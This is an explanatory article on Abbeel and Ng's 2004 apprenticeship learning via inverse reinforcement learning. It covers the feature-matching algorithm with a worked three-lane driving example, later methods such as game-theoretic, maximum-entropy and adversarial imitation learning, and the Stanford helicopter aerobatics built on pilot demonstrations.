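# Abbeel and Ng's apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning

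## How the algorithm learns from an expert without being given a reward

Apprenticeship learning via inverse reinforcement learning teaches a computer a task from an expert's demonstrations when nobody can write down exactly what counts as doing the task well. Pieter Abbeel and Andrew Ng of Stanford University presented the method at a machine learning conference in 2004. It measures certain properties of the expert's behaviour, such as how much time a driver spends in each lane, and searches for behaviour with the same averages. Stanford researchers later taught a model helicopter aerobatics from pilots' demonstrations, and people who want AI systems to learn human values have also drawn on the 2004 work.

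*Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) uses highway driving to show why a reward is hard to specify. A driver keeps a safe distance from the car ahead, stays away from the kerb and well away from pedestrians, holds a reasonable speed, perhaps slightly prefers the middle lane, and avoids changing lanes too often. To program a car to do this by the usual methods, an engineer has to assign an exact number to each of these wishes, and the numbers have to settle every trade-off between them. Abbeel and Ng could both drive, but they did not believe they could state those numbers with any confidence. A goal such as "personal happiness", their example, is easy to state in English, but a program cannot compute it from the positions of cars. Engineers mostly adjusted the numbers by hand until the behaviour looked right. From conversations in industry and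 their own work with robots, Abbeel and Ng judged this to be a significant barrier to wider use of these methods. People teach a teenager to drive by demonstrating, without specifying any numbers.

### Rewards, policies and the trouble with copying

A state describes the situation at one moment, such as a simulated car's lane and the positions of the cars around it. An action is something the driver can do next, such as steer into the left lane. A policy is a rule that gives the action to take, or the probability of taking each action, in each state. A reward function scores each state, and the learner tries to maximize its total score, with later scores counting for less. A discount factor γ between 0 and 1 multiplies the score at step t by γ^t, so with γ = 0.99 a score a hundred steps away counts for a little over a third of the same score now.

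Reinforcement learning (RL) means finding a policy that collects as much reward as possible under a known reward function. To find out where actions lead, it also needs either a dynamics model, which predicts the next state from the current state and action, or an environment to practise in. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) instead infers a reward function from observed behaviour. Ng and Russell (2000) had already derived several algorithms for this in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. Apprenticeship learning is the wider term for learning to perform a task from an expert's demonstrations, by any method.

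Most earlier apprenticeship learning methods used no rewards and trained a function from states to actions on the expert's recorded choices, an approach now called behaviour cloning. One exception made a robot arm retrace a demonstrated path by penalising it for straying. Abbeel and Ng point out that blindly retracing the expert's path would not work on a highway, because the traffic pattern is different each time.

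Copying actions state by state has a related problem. The state includes the surrounding cars, so a new drive brings states that the expert never faced, and the recorded actions do not show what to do in them. In *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) describe how errors build up. A slightly wrong action leads to a slightly unfamiliar state, where the next action is more likely to be wrong, until the robot is far from anything in its training data. They give the example of a robot that has to cross a city quickly. Learning to turn right at a particular intersection gives it little guidance at intersections the expert never visited, but if it learns that the expert favours roads with higher speed limits and fewer stop signs, it can plan a route through streets that appear in no demonstration.

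Copying can work, and robotics uses it heavily. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, reports that copying's success depends on whether the demonstrations cover the states the robot meets in operation, and that human demonstrations have solved tasks on which the competing RL methods failed. But covering those states requires data, and Abbeel and Ng had only two minutes of simulated driving per demonstration.

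### What the algorithm measures

Abbeel and Ng assume that the expert is trying, not necessarily with success, to maximise a reward function of a simple form. A designer first lists the features, which are measured properties of a state, each on a scale from 0 to 1. Their driving simulator had fifteen. Five recorded the car's position across the road (three lanes, plus off-road on either side) and ten recorded the distance to the closest car in its lane. Write φ(s) for the list of feature values in state s. The reward is a weighted sum of them:

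R(s) = w·φ(s) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + … + wₖφₖ(s)

The weights w determine how much each feature adds to or subtracts from the reward. The learner knows the features but not the weights. Abbeel and Ng require the absolute values of the weights to add up to at most 1, which keeps the reward of every state between −1 and 1. The designer can add features to let the weighted sum represent more reward functions, and with a separate feature for every state-action pair, it can represent any reward function.

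The value of a policy π is the discounted total of reward that it collects on average, E[Σ γ^t R(s_t)], where E stands for the average over everything that chance may bring. Put the weighted sum in place of R. The weights are the same at every step and in every run, so they come out in front:

value of π = E[Σ γ^t w·φ(s_t)] = w·E[Σ γ^t φ(s_t)] = w·μ(π)

The last symbol, μ(π), stands for the policy's feature expectations, which are the discounted totals of each feature that the policy collects on average. These k numbers contain everything about the policy's behaviour that bears on the reward, however complicated that behaviour is. The rest of the method depends on this, and on the fact that we can measure them without knowing the weights.

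The algorithm estimates the expert's feature expectations, μ_E, from recorded demonstrations. It sums the discounted feature values along each demonstration, stopping once discounting has made the remaining terms negligible, and averages the sums. It can estimate the feature expectations of any of the learner's policies in the same way, using runs in a simulator.

Suppose now that the learner has a policy whose feature expectations lie within a small distance ε of the expert's, so that ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ ε, where the bars mean ordinary straight-line length. Its performance can then differ from the expert's only by so much:

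|w·μ(π) − w·μ_E| = |w·(μ(π) − μ_E)| ≤ ‖w‖ × ‖μ(π) − μ_E‖ ≤ 1 × ε = ε

The first inequality is the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, by which the dot product of two vectors is never larger than the product of their lengths. The second holds because a weight vector whose absolute values add up to at most 1 also has a length of at most 1. The bound holds for every allowed w, including the expert's own weights. The learner therefore performs within ε of the expert, as measured by those weights, without anyone having to know them.

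Abbeel and Ng's algorithm does not have to find the expert's true reward, because it needs only a policy whose feature expectations match the expert's. Finding the true reward is difficult because one policy can be optimal for many different reward functions. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018), a survey, classes the problem as ill-posed for this reason. Gammelli and colleagues give the extreme case, in which all the reward weights are zero, so every policy scores the same and any expert is optimal.

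### The procedure

What remains is to find a policy that matches. The algorithm runs as follows.

1. Choose the features.
2. Estimate μ_E from the demonstrations.
3. Take any policy as a starting point and measure its feature expectations.
4. Find the weights, of length at most 1, on which the expert most outdoes the policies collected so far. The size of the expert's lead is the gap t.
5. If t is no larger than ε, stop.
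6. Otherwise, solve the RL problem with those weights as the reward function, add the resulting policy to the collection, measure its feature expectations, and go back to the search for weights.
7. After stopping, pick one policy from the collection by inspection, or mix several.

Abbeel and Ng give two versions of the search for weights. The max-margin version compares the expert with every policy in the collection and picks the weights that make the expert's smallest lead over any of them as large as possible. A support vector machine, a standard classifier, uses the same calculation to separate two groups of points by the widest margin. The calculation requires a quadratic programming solver.

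The projection version needs only arithmetic. It keeps one running point m, which holds the feature expectations of a mixture of the policies so far. At the start m is μ(π₀), the feature expectations of the starting policy, and the weights are w = μ_E − m. Each time the RL step returns a new policy πᵢ, the update is:

α = [(μ(πᵢ) − m)·(μ_E − m)] / [(μ(πᵢ) − m)·(μ(πᵢ) − m)]

new m = m + α(μ(πᵢ) − m)

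new w = μ_E − new m

new t = ‖μ_E − new m‖

In geometric terms, one draws the line from m to the new policy's point, moves m along it to the place nearest the expert, and takes as weights the arrow from there to the expert. Among all weights of length 1, those that point along this arrow give the expert the largest lead over the mixture, and the lead equals the length of the arrow. (The w in the update is usually shorter than 1. That does no harm, since multiplying a reward function by a positive constant does not change which policy is best.)

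The gap shrinks because the RL step returns the best policy for the current weights. Under those weights, the new policy does at least as well as the expert, provided that the expert's feature expectations are attainable. The new policy's feature expectations therefore lie at least as far along the arrow from m to μ_E as μ_E does, so the line from m to them contains a point closer to μ_E than m was. Abbeel and Ng prove that repeating this step brings the gap below any ε > 0 in a finite number of rounds.

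In *Apprenticeship Learning via Frank-Wolfe*, Zahavy, Cohen and colleagues (2019) update the mixture of policies during the search, so it is ready when the search stops. At each update they multiply the share of every earlier policy by 1 − α and give the new policy the share α. The shares make sense only if α is between 0 and 1, which it always is when μ_E is exact. But an estimate of μ_E from a few demonstrations may not match anything a policy can do. In that case α can fall outside the range, and they clip it. Zahavy and colleagues also show that the projection version is a case of the Frank-Wolfe method, a 1956 technique for minimizing a function over a convex set. Here the set is all the feature expectations that some mixture of policies can reach. It can have too many corners to list, because a problem with five actions and a thousand states has 5^1000 policies that pick one fixed action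 per state. The algorithm doesn't need the list, because it solves one RL problem per round instead.

The final choice is needed because the stopping rule of the max-margin version guarantees only that, for any allowed weights, some policy in the collection performs within ε of the expert. Which policy that is depends on the weights, which are unknown. Abbeel and Ng give two ways to choose. A person can examine the policies and pick one that behaves acceptably, as Abbeel and Ng did in their driving simulator; a small extension of the method keeps the number to examine at or below k + 1, where k is the number of features. Alternatively, a quadratic program can find the mixture of policies whose feature expectations are closest to μ_E, and the Cauchy-Schwarz bound then applies directly to that mixture.

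To run a mixed policy, the agent picks one of several policies at random at the start and follows it to the end. The mixed policy's feature expectations are the average of the component policies' feature expectations, weighted by the probability of picking each policy.

### A three-lane example

Take a road with three lanes and two features, one for being in the right lane and one for being in the middle lane. The left lane has no feature, so a car that stays there collects (0, 0). Multiplying all feature expectations by 1 − γ turns the discounted totals into shares of driving time, in which early moments count a little more than late ones. The expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane, 30% in the middle and the remaining 10% on the left, which gives μ_E = (0.6, 0.3). To keep the RL step trivial, let the learner have just three policies: always left at (0, 0), always right at (1, 0)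 and always middle at (0, 1). The projection version, starting from always left, goes like this:

| Round | Mixture (left / right / middle) | Running point m | Weights μ_E − m | Gap | Best policy for these weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 0% / 0% | (0, 0) | (0.6, 0.3) | 0.671 | always right |
| 2 | 40% / 60% / 0% | (0.6, 0) | (0, 0.3) | 0.300 | always middle |
| 3 | 31% / 47% / 22% | (0.468, 0.221) | (0.132, 0.079) | 0.154 | always right |

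In round 1 the weights are 0.6 for the right lane, 0.3 for the middle and 0 for the left, so the RL step returns "always right". The point nearest to (0.6, 0.3) on the line from (0, 0) to (1, 0) is (0.6, 0), so α is 0.6. The remaining shortfall is all in the middle lane, so the next policy is "always middle". The line now runs from (0.6, 0) to (0, 1), a step of (−0.6, 1). Its dot product with the weights (0, 0.3) is 0.3 and its squared length is 1.36, so α = 0.3/1.36, or about 0.221. Moving m by that fraction of the step gives the third row.

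With ε set at 0.2, the search would stop at that point. One can check the bound with made-up reward weights, such as 0.7 for the right lane and 0.3 for the middle. With these weights, the expert receives a reward of 0.51 per unit of time and the mixture receives about 0.39. The difference of 0.12 is within the bound of 0.154.

With a smaller ε, the projection version continues, but slowly. The RL step returns "always right" a second time, the gap falls to 0.124, and further rounds keep changing the proportions of three policies already in the collection. The closest mixture of the three is 10% "always left", 60% "always right" and 30% "always middle", which matches (0.6, 0.3) exactly. The closing quadratic program finds this mixture immediately, as does the max-margin version, whose gap is zero as soon as its collection contains all three policies.

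The resulting mixed policy picks a lane at random before each drive and stays in it throughout. It picks the left lane in 10% of drives, the middle in 30% and the right in 60%. An expert who moves between lanes but spends the same share of time in each has the same feature expectations, even though none of the learner's drives looks like one of the expert's.

Syed, Bowling and Schapire (2008), in *Apprenticeship Learning Using Linear Programming*, prefer stationary policies, which choose actions based only on the current state, because they are simpler to describe and prescribe more natural behaviour. They show that any mixed policy can be converted into a stationary one of equal value. The method calculates the discounted frequency with which the mixture takes each action in each state, and the new policy chooses its actions in each state in those proportions. This would change little on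 the three-lane road. If every drive begins on a slip road, only the always-right policy visits the right lane, so the converted policy, like the mixture, picks a lane on the slip road and stays in it.

The weights in the table measure where the mixture still falls short of the expert, not what the expert prefers. In round 2 the right lane has a weight of zero, although the expert spends most of the drive there, because the mixture already matched the expert's 60% of right-lane driving. More searching would not have found better weights, because the expert's score is an average of the three lanes' scores and cannot beat the best of them. Unless both features have a weight of zero, always keeping to the best-scoring lane outscores the expert.

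In Arbital's *Apprenticeship learning and mimicry*, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano prefers to call the learned reward function a classifier, one that distinguishes the expert's behaviour from the learner's. Abbeel and Ng call the search for weights an inverse RL step, but note that the algorithm does not necessarily recover the expert's reward function. Their performance guarantee depends only on the match between the learner's feature expectations and the expert's.

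## How to judge the result, and the ways the method fails

How close the match comes depends on how long the search runs and how well the demonstrations measure the expert. Abbeel and Ng prove a theorem about each. The first covers the search. With k features, the gap falls to ε or below after at most n rounds, where

n = O( k/((1−γ)²ε²) × log( k/((1−γ)ε) ) )

The O means the formula leaves out a constant factor. The theorem assumes that the learner has the expert's exact feature expectations and that the RL step returns the best policy for the current weights.

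The second theorem covers a learner that has to estimate μ_E from m independent demonstrations. With probability at least 1 − δ, its policy scores no more than ε below the expert if

m ≥ 2k/(ε(1−γ))² × log(2k/δ)

The method's performance guarantee holds for every allowed set of weights, provided the true reward is a weighted sum of the listed features. If the true reward departs from such a sum, the loss grows in proportion to the largest departure in any state. Even small departures add up over time. With γ = 0.99, a missing reward of 0.01 in every state is worth 1 in total.

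### How many demonstrations are enough

With 64 features, γ = 0.99, a 5% chance of failure and ε = 1, the formula gives about 10 million demonstrations (128/0.0001 × ln 2560, since ε(1−γ) = 0.01). The reward is at most 1 per step, so no policy can be worth more than 100, and ε = 1 means accuracy to within one point out of 100.

The figure is large because the proof covers the worst case. It requires each of the 64 estimated averages to be within 1/16 of a point, and it relies on Hoeffding's inequality, which holds however much the demonstrations differ. Loosening ε to 10 cuts the number of demonstrations to about 100,000. The number of states does not appear in the formula, so a larger map with the same features needs no more demonstrations.

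A few demonstrations were enough in Abbeel and Ng's own test, which used a grid of 128 by 128 squares, divided into 64 blocks with one feature per block. The agent chooses one of four directions, but 30% of the time it moves at random instead. About one block in ten carries a reward, and the expert follows the best policy for those rewards. They compared their algorithm with three kinds of copying. The first repeats the expert's action in any square the expert has visited and acts at random elsewhere. The second chooses each action in a block as often as the expert did there, and the third always takes the expert's most frequent action in the block. The algorithm approached the expert's score with far fewer demonstrations than any of the three. The two block-by-block methods never reached that score because one rule for a whole block is too crude.

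The comparison favoured the algorithm in some ways. The algorithm had an exact solver and full knowledge of how the grid works, neither of which the copying rules use. Abbeel and Ng scored it by the best policy in its collection, which no one could identify without knowing the reward. They also set up the experiment so that the algorithm had the right features.

### Five ways to drive

The driving simulator had no true reward. One author drove for two minutes in each of five styles. The "nice" driver avoids collisions above all, then prefers the right, middle and left lanes in that order, with the verge last. The "nasty" driver hits as many cars as possible. A third style keeps to the right lane but swerves off the road to avoid other cars, a fourth drives beside the road and comes back on to hit them, and a fifth stays in the middle lane and ignores other cars. The car moves at a fixed 25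 metres per second, faster than the traffic, so a careful driver sometimes has to leave the road. For each style, Abbeel and Ng ran 30 rounds and chose a policy by inspection.

| Feature | Nice driver | Learned policy | Weight | Nasty driver | Learned policy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collision | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.077 | 11.7% | 13.3% | 0.234 |
| Off-road, left | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.044 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.110 |
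| Left lane | 13.3% | 9.0% | 0.008 | 6.3% | 10.5% | 0.009 |
| Middle lane | 20.3% | 22.9% | 0.008 | 46.7% | 32.0% | 0.049 |
| Right lane | 59.8% | 60.4% | 0.032 | 47.0% | 57.6% | 0.058 |
| Off-road, right | 6.6% | 7.6% | −0.004 | 0.0% | 0.0% | −0.006 |

The percentages are shares of driving time. Abbeel and Ng judged that the algorithm had reproduced all five styles. The weights also mostly make sense, although the theory gives no guarantee about them. For example, collisions have a negative weight for the nice driver and a large positive one for the nasty driver.

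The learned policy matches the nasty driver's lane use poorly. The driver spent 47% of the time in the middle lane, while the policy spent 32%. If the driver had cared only about being in the middle lane, the policy would have received about a third less reward than the demonstration. The policy hit cars slightly more often than the driver, who was trying to hit them. The theorems guarantee that the best mixture of policies will closely match the demonstration's averages, but they don't guarantee this for a single policy chosen by eye.

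Abbeel and Ng note that they could not report how well the policies performed because they had no true reward. Their test can show that the feature averages match and that a person watching recognises the style, but not that the learner drives as well by the demonstrator's own standards, which may include things outside the fifteen features. For example, Abbeel and Ng count "not changing lanes too often" as part of good driving, but no feature in the simulator measures it.

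### When the expert is bad

A learner that matches an expert also matches the expert's faults. In *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning* (2007), Syed and Schapire pointed out that the learner is guaranteed to do almost as well as the expert "but also almost as badly". In their driving simulator, a demonstrator drove slowly while trying to hit cars and leave the road, and had 2.23 collisions and 8 off-road events per second. The projection version of Abbeel and Ng's method reproduced both figures exactly, and the slow speed too.

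Their remedy needs one more piece of knowledge, which is whether each feature is good or bad. The designer defines every feature so that more of it is better, and the weights can then be any non-negative numbers that add up to 1. Syed and Schapire treat learning as a game. The learner picks a mixed policy ψ, and an opponent picks the weights that make the learner look worst beside the expert:

v* = max over ψ of min over w of [ w·μ(ψ) − w·μ_E ]

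The value v* is never negative. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, v* is the same if the opponent chooses the weights first, and for any fixed weights some policy does at least as well as the expert. When v* is positive, the learner beats the expert whatever the true weights are.

On the three-lane road, suppose the designer knows that the right and middle lanes are both at least as good as the left. The expert spends 60% of the time in the right lane, 30% in the middle and 10% in the left. The learner does best by avoiding the left lane and splitting that 10% equally between the other two, for 65% right and 35% middle. It then scores 0.05 more per unit of time than the expert under every allowed weighting. If the designer has the signs of the weights wrong and the left lane is actually the best, the learner does worse than the expert.

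To find such a policy, Syed and Schapire's algorithm keeps a weight for each feature and, in each round, solves an RL problem with those weights. It then shrinks the weights most for the features on which the new policy compares best with the expert, so the next round concentrates on the others. The final policy is an equal mixture of the policies from all rounds. The number of rounds grows as O(ln k), compared with O(k ln k) for Abbeel and Ng's algorithm.

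With the bad demonstrator, this learner drove at medium speed without colliding or leaving the road. Syed and Schapire got the same result when they ran the algorithm with no expert at all, so the improvement came from the signs of the features, not from the demonstration. When a second demonstrator drove fast without regard for collisions, the learner kept the speed and cut collisions from 1.1 to 0.5 per second. A designer who doesn't know whether a feature should raise or lower the reward can include both the feature and its negative. Doing this for every feature forces v* to zero, and the learner goes back to matching the expert.

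### When too many answers fit

Matching a good expert's feature averages may still not determine a single policy or reward function. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008) observe in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that many policies share the same feature averages and many reward functions make the same policy optimal. On the three-lane road, the expert is optimal only if all the reward weights are zero, which makes every other way of driving optimal too.

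Ziebart and colleagues consider probability distributions over whole paths. Among those that match the expert's feature averages, they choose the one with the highest entropy, meaning the one that spreads its probability as evenly as the match allows. When actions have predictable results, it has the form

P(path) = e^(θ·f) / Z

Here f is the list of the path's feature totals, θ the weights, and Z the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Paths with equal reward are equally likely, and one extra unit of reward makes a path about 2.7 times as likely.

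Suppose each drive on the three-lane road is a single choice of lane, and the expert picks the right lane six times as often as the left and the middle lane three times as often as the left. With the left lane's weight set to zero, the right lane's weight is ln 6, or about 1.79, and the middle lane's is ln 3, or about 1.10. These weights rank the lanes, which the projection version's weights don't do reliably because they are only the remaining mismatch. Ziebart and colleagues use the mismatch only to adjust θ, which keeps its value once the mismatch is gone.

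The single answer depends on assuming that people take better paths exponentially more often and that any other variation in their choices is noise. A driver who uses the left lane on one trip in ten because the exit is on that side would get the same weights as one who does it out of carelessness.

Ziebart and colleagues tested their own IRL method on GPS records from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh, covering more than 100,000 miles. They described each route by 22 features, such as miles on each type of road and the number of left turns, and predicted 7,403 trips held out from training. The predicted route shared 78.8% of its distance with the driver's actual route, compared with 72.4% for always predicting the fastest route and 75.3% for maximum margin planning, another IRL method. They did not include Abbeel and Ng's algorithm in the comparison. The gain over the fastest route is modest,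 and the test covers only what drivers do, which is easier to check than what they value.

### Features and their scale

All of these methods start from a hand-written list of features. Neu and Szepesvári (2007), in *Apprenticeship Learning using Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Gradient Methods*, argue that Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also depends on a hidden assumption about the features' units. Suppose the designer of the three-lane road records the middle lane as 0.1 instead of 1. The expert's averages become (0.6, 0.03). After one update, the projection version has a mixture of 60% "always right" and 40% "always left", with averages (0.6, 0), so the gap is 0.03. With ε set at 0.2, the search stops there, and the learner never uses the middle lane. On the original scale, the gap for this mixture was 0.3, so the search continued.

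The theorem is still true here, because it covers only weights up to 1, and an expert who values only time in the middle lane, at one point per unit, now needs a weight of 10 on the shrunken feature. But the designer does not know the expert's weights, so they cannot tell whether the scale is safe.

Neu and Szepesvári propose adjusting the reward until a slightly softened version of its best policy chooses the same actions as the expert. They compute adjustments that depend little on how the designer has scaled or combined the features. On a 10 by 10 grid with five features, they measured the squared difference between the learned and the expert's action probabilities. Adding random noise to the features raised this error from 0.047 to 0.247 for the max-margin version of Abbeel and Ng's method and from 0.005 to 0.016 for Neu and Szepesvári's. The measure favours their method, which minimises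 this kind of difference, while Abbeel and Ng aim to match the expert's reward, which different actions can also earn. The max-margin results also varied widely between runs. Still, the fivefold increase is a reason for caution when the designer is unsure of the features.

Adding every feature one can think of is not a solution. In the gridworld, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm needed fewer demonstrations when they told it which blocks carried rewards. In *Feature Construction for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Levine, Popović and Koltun (2010) compared the algorithm with their own method in a highway simulation with many irrelevant features. For a law-abiding driver, Abbeel and Ng's algorithm had a misprediction rate of 38.6%, hardly better than the 42.7% of a random baseline. Its average speed was 1.05, while the expert's was 2.41. Levine and colleagues' method, which builds new features from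 the ones supplied and drops those that don't help, had a misprediction rate of 22.9% and an average speed of 2.31.

### The cost of an RL problem in every round

The 2004 algorithm solves a complete RL problem in each round. With the numbers used above for the demonstrations, and the unknown constant set to 1, the first theorem's upper bound is more than five million rounds. Abbeel and Ng's experiments used about 30, but solving even 30 RL problems takes a lot of computation when the task is hard.

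Zahavy and colleagues reduce the number of rounds with "away steps", which take probability away from a policy that has turned out to be unhelpful. The ordinary update can only lower that policy's share by adding others. On the three-lane road, "always left" still had a 31% share of the mixture in round 3, compared with 10% in the closest mixture. An away step at that point cuts the share to 11% and the gap from 0.154 to 0.015, while the ordinary update only cuts the gap to 0.124. With away steps, the number of rounds grows with log(1/ε) instead of 1/ε².

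The other way is to reduce the computation in each round. Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016), in *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, replaced the full RL run with one small policy improvement. In each round, their method runs the current policy, finds the reward weights under which it does worst relative to the expert, and adjusts the policy slightly to do better under those weights. The method could train neural network policies on tasks with hundreds of measurements per state, but the reward was still a weighted sum of given features.

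In the same year, Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, removed the list of features as well. They train a second neural network, the discriminator, to distinguish the learner's state-action pairs from the expert's. Training alternates between improving the discriminator slightly and adjusting the policy slightly so that the discriminator is less able to distinguish its behaviour from the expert's. Christiano calls the learned reward a classifier, and here it literally is one. In the ideal case, the learner matches how often the expert takes each action in each state, and only one stationary policy does that. This removes the ambiguity about policies, along with any hope of improving on a bad expert.

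Ho and Ermon tested their method on nine simulated control tasks with known cost functions, so they could measure performance directly. On the harder tasks, it almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance. Feature matching did well on the simple tasks, but on a four-legged "ant" it did worse than choosing actions at random. On a simulated humanoid, the new method equalled the expert, while behaviour cloning never got above 60% of the expert's performance. Cloning did need less data on a task of reaching for a target. The new method needed about as much practice in the simulator as training the expert by ordinary RL with the true cost function. Its total computation is therefore roughly that of solving one RL problem, whereas the 2004 algorithm solves one in every round.

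Training two networks against each other can be unstable, and recent work has returned to matching features directly. In *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching*, Jain, Wiltzer and colleagues (2024) train a network to predict the discounted feature totals that follow any state and action. The weights are the difference between the expert's totals and the learner's, as in the projection version, and each policy update is a small step toward reducing it. Another network learns the features during training. Jain and colleagues tried six kinds of features, and the best came from training that network to predict the next state.

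They gave each method a single demonstration on ten simulated tasks, and their method scored 16% higher on average than its competitors. It beat behaviour cloning without seeing the expert's actions, which cloning requires, so it might in principle learn from video. But it needed a million steps of practice per task, as many as the demonstrator had needed to learn the task with a reward. The demonstrator was itself a trained program, and the learned features may not represent what a human expert cares about.

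Behavioral cloning is weakest when it has only one demonstration. With enough data, it reached satisfactory results on four of Ho and Ermon's harder tasks, including the ant task, and roboticists still use it heavily.

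## What the Stanford helicopters learned from their pilots

Between 2006 and 2010, Abbeel, Ng and their colleagues used pilots' demonstrations to teach radio-controlled helicopters to fly aerobatics. The demonstrations mainly gave the computer a path to follow and a way to predict how the helicopter would respond to its controls. The team chose the reward weights themselves, and when they tried the 2004 algorithm on a helicopter, they did not trust the weights it produced. The flights are commonly described as IRL on a real machine, which is only partly right. *The Ultimate Pilot Program*, a commentary published in 2009 with one of the team's articles, describes them this way, as a case of learning the reward function from expert behaviour.

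### Flips, rolls and funnels

In 2006 (the proceedings are dated 2007), Abbeel, Coates and colleagues reported in *An Application of Reinforcement Learning to Aerobatic Helicopter Flight* four manoeuvres that no computer had flown before: a forward flip, a sideways roll at low speed and two kinds of funnel. In a funnel, the helicopter flies sideways around a circle with its tail or nose pointing at the centre, pitched steeply so that the rotor's thrust holds it in the turn.

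The team wrote a target trajectory for each manoeuvre by hand, and the reward penalised the helicopter for leaving it. The reward was a weighted sum of 24 features, including the squared errors in position, speed and orientation, the squared control inputs, the squared change in those inputs from one moment to the next, and squared errors accumulated over time. The weights determined, for example, how far the helicopter should tilt to get back into position.

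The 2004 algorithm addresses this problem, where the features are known but the weights are unknown. Abbeel and colleagues ran it on a recording of a pilot's flight, but the intermediate weights were often unsafe to fly. They do not explain why, though the three-lane example suggests a reason. The weights in a single round can omit something important, as they omitted the right lane in round 2. A simulated car can drive under such a reward, and the next round corrects it, but a helicopter flying under weights that omit its height could crash. A mixed policy doesn't remove the danger, because it can perform well on average and still destroy the helicopter on one flight.

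The researchers adjusted the reward weights by hand. After each attempt, they raised or lowered the weights of the features on which the helicopter differed most from the pilot. For the flip, they spent about an hour choosing weights to get a controller that could flip indefinitely in the simulator. The real helicopter oscillated, which it did not do under the pilot's control, so they increased the penalty for changing the controls quickly. They used the same weights for the roll. They wrote that this followed "the philosophy, but not the strict formulation" of the inverse reinforcement learning algorithm.

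The funnels were the most accurate of the four. Over twelve circuits of a circle with a radius of 5 metres, the helicopter's typical (root-mean-square) position error was 1.5 metres and its heading error 15 degrees. Expert pilots can keep up that performance for at most one or two circuits. The accuracy was partly due to including the accumulated heading error in the reward. Without it, the heading was off by 20 to 40 degrees, and the controllers often failed completely.

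The pilot's flights also supplied data for the dynamics model. Many RL methods learn how a system behaves by visiting states that their model predicts badly, which would crash a helicopter. Abbeel and colleagues instead fitted a model to the pilot's flights, designed a controller in simulation and tested it on the helicopter. If it flew badly, they added the new flight data to the model and tried again, never needing more than three rounds.

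### Where hand-written paths failed

The helicopter performed flips and rolls reliably, but only at the level of a novice pilot. The team next tried the tic-toc, in which the helicopter points its tail at the ground and swings back and forth like an upside-down pendulum. Pitch, thrust, height and sideways movement affect one another in this manoeuvre, and every path the team wrote by hand failed.

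Replaying the pilot's stick movements would not have worked either. According to *Stanford's 'autonomous' helicopters teach themselves to fly* (2008), a university news release, gusts of wind make every flight different. A controller that corrects errors during flight can still use a recorded flight as its target, and Stanford's project page lists flips and rolls from a single demonstration in June 2007. But the controller then tries to reproduce the pilot's mistakes too. Even an expert drifts during aerobatics, so no single flight is quite what he intended.

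By September 2007 the team was combining several demonstrations. Coates, Abbeel and Ng published the method in *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (2008), and Abbeel, Coates and Ng gave the full account in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning* (2010).

### Inferring the path the pilot meant to fly

The method starts with 20 minutes of flight data, during which the pilot moves each control through its range. From this the team fits a rough dynamics model, which they can reuse for every manoeuvre. It predicts how the helicopter's movement and rotation will change. Leaving out some terms for the helicopter's own rotation, the acceleration along the rotor's axis is

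acceleration = A·w + g + C·u + D + noise

where w is the speed along that axis, g the part of gravity that acts along it, and u the control that changes the pitch of the rotor blades. The numbers A, C and D come from the flight data. The model leaves out the air that the rotor has set in motion, which strongly affects the helicopter. In some aerobatic manoeuvres its vertical acceleration was wrong by as much as three times the acceleration of gravity.

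The pilot then flies the manoeuvre, or a whole airshow, about ten times. The team usually keeps the best five or so.

Averaging these flights second by second would not give a usable path, because the pilot's pace varies. If a flip takes him 1.0 seconds in one demonstration and 1.1 seconds in another, then after 5.5 seconds of continuous flipping the helicopter is upside down in the first and upright in the second. He has to reverse the rotor's thrust when the helicopter is upside down, so the average thrust at that moment is close to zero, and a helicopter that followed the average would fall.

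Even after the flights are lined up in time, their average may break the laws of motion. Suppose the helicopter holds its height in two demonstrations, tilted 30 degrees to the left in one and 30 degrees to the right in the other. At that tilt, it needs a thrust of about 1.15 times its weight. The average is a level helicopter with the same thrust at a constant height, but a level helicopter with that much thrust would climb.

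Coates and colleagues instead assume that the pilot had one path in mind and that each demonstration is an imperfect recording of it. The hidden path has a state z(t) at each moment t, which includes the control inputs. Two equations connect it to the recordings:

z(t+1) = f(z(t)) + b(t) + noise

y(j) = z(τ(j)) + d(j) + noise

In the first equation, f is the rough dynamics model, and b(t) corrects the model's consistent errors at that point in the manoeuvre. This equation keeps the hidden path close to one the helicopter can fly. In the second equation, y(j) is the j-th sample of a demonstration, τ(j) is the corresponding time on the hidden path, and d(j) is the pilot's slow drift out of position. Between samples, τ moves forward by one, two or three steps, so a demonstration can run faster or slower than the hidden path.

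If the alignment τ were known, finding the path would be a standard problem, and if the path were known, so would finding the alignment. The algorithm therefore alternates between the two:

1. Start by spacing each demonstration's samples evenly along the hidden path.
2. Estimate the hidden path with a Kalman smoother, a method that combines noisy measurements with a model of how the state changes. It uses all the demonstrations at once, including what happens later in each flight.
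3. Re-estimate how large each kind of noise is.
4. Keep the estimated path fixed and realign each demonstration with it.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the estimates settle.

Step 4 uses dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition that matches recordings of the same words at different speeds. It works through a demonstration sample by sample and calculates

Q(j, t) = fit of sample j to moment t + max over t′ of [ Q(j−1, t′) + log-probability of moving from t′ to t ]

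where t′ is one, two or three steps before t. Q(j, t) is the best score that the first j samples can have if sample j belongs to moment t. At the end, the algorithm takes the best final score and traces back the choices that led to it. Keeping the path fixed during this step is a shortcut, and the team has no guarantee that it improves the overall fit, but it worked well in their experiments.

The pilot can also add advice. The team specified that the helicopter should stay in one place during flips, rolls and tic-tocs, and that loops in the airshow should lie in a vertical plane. Nobody specified that loops should be round, but the inferred loops were rounder than the pilot's.

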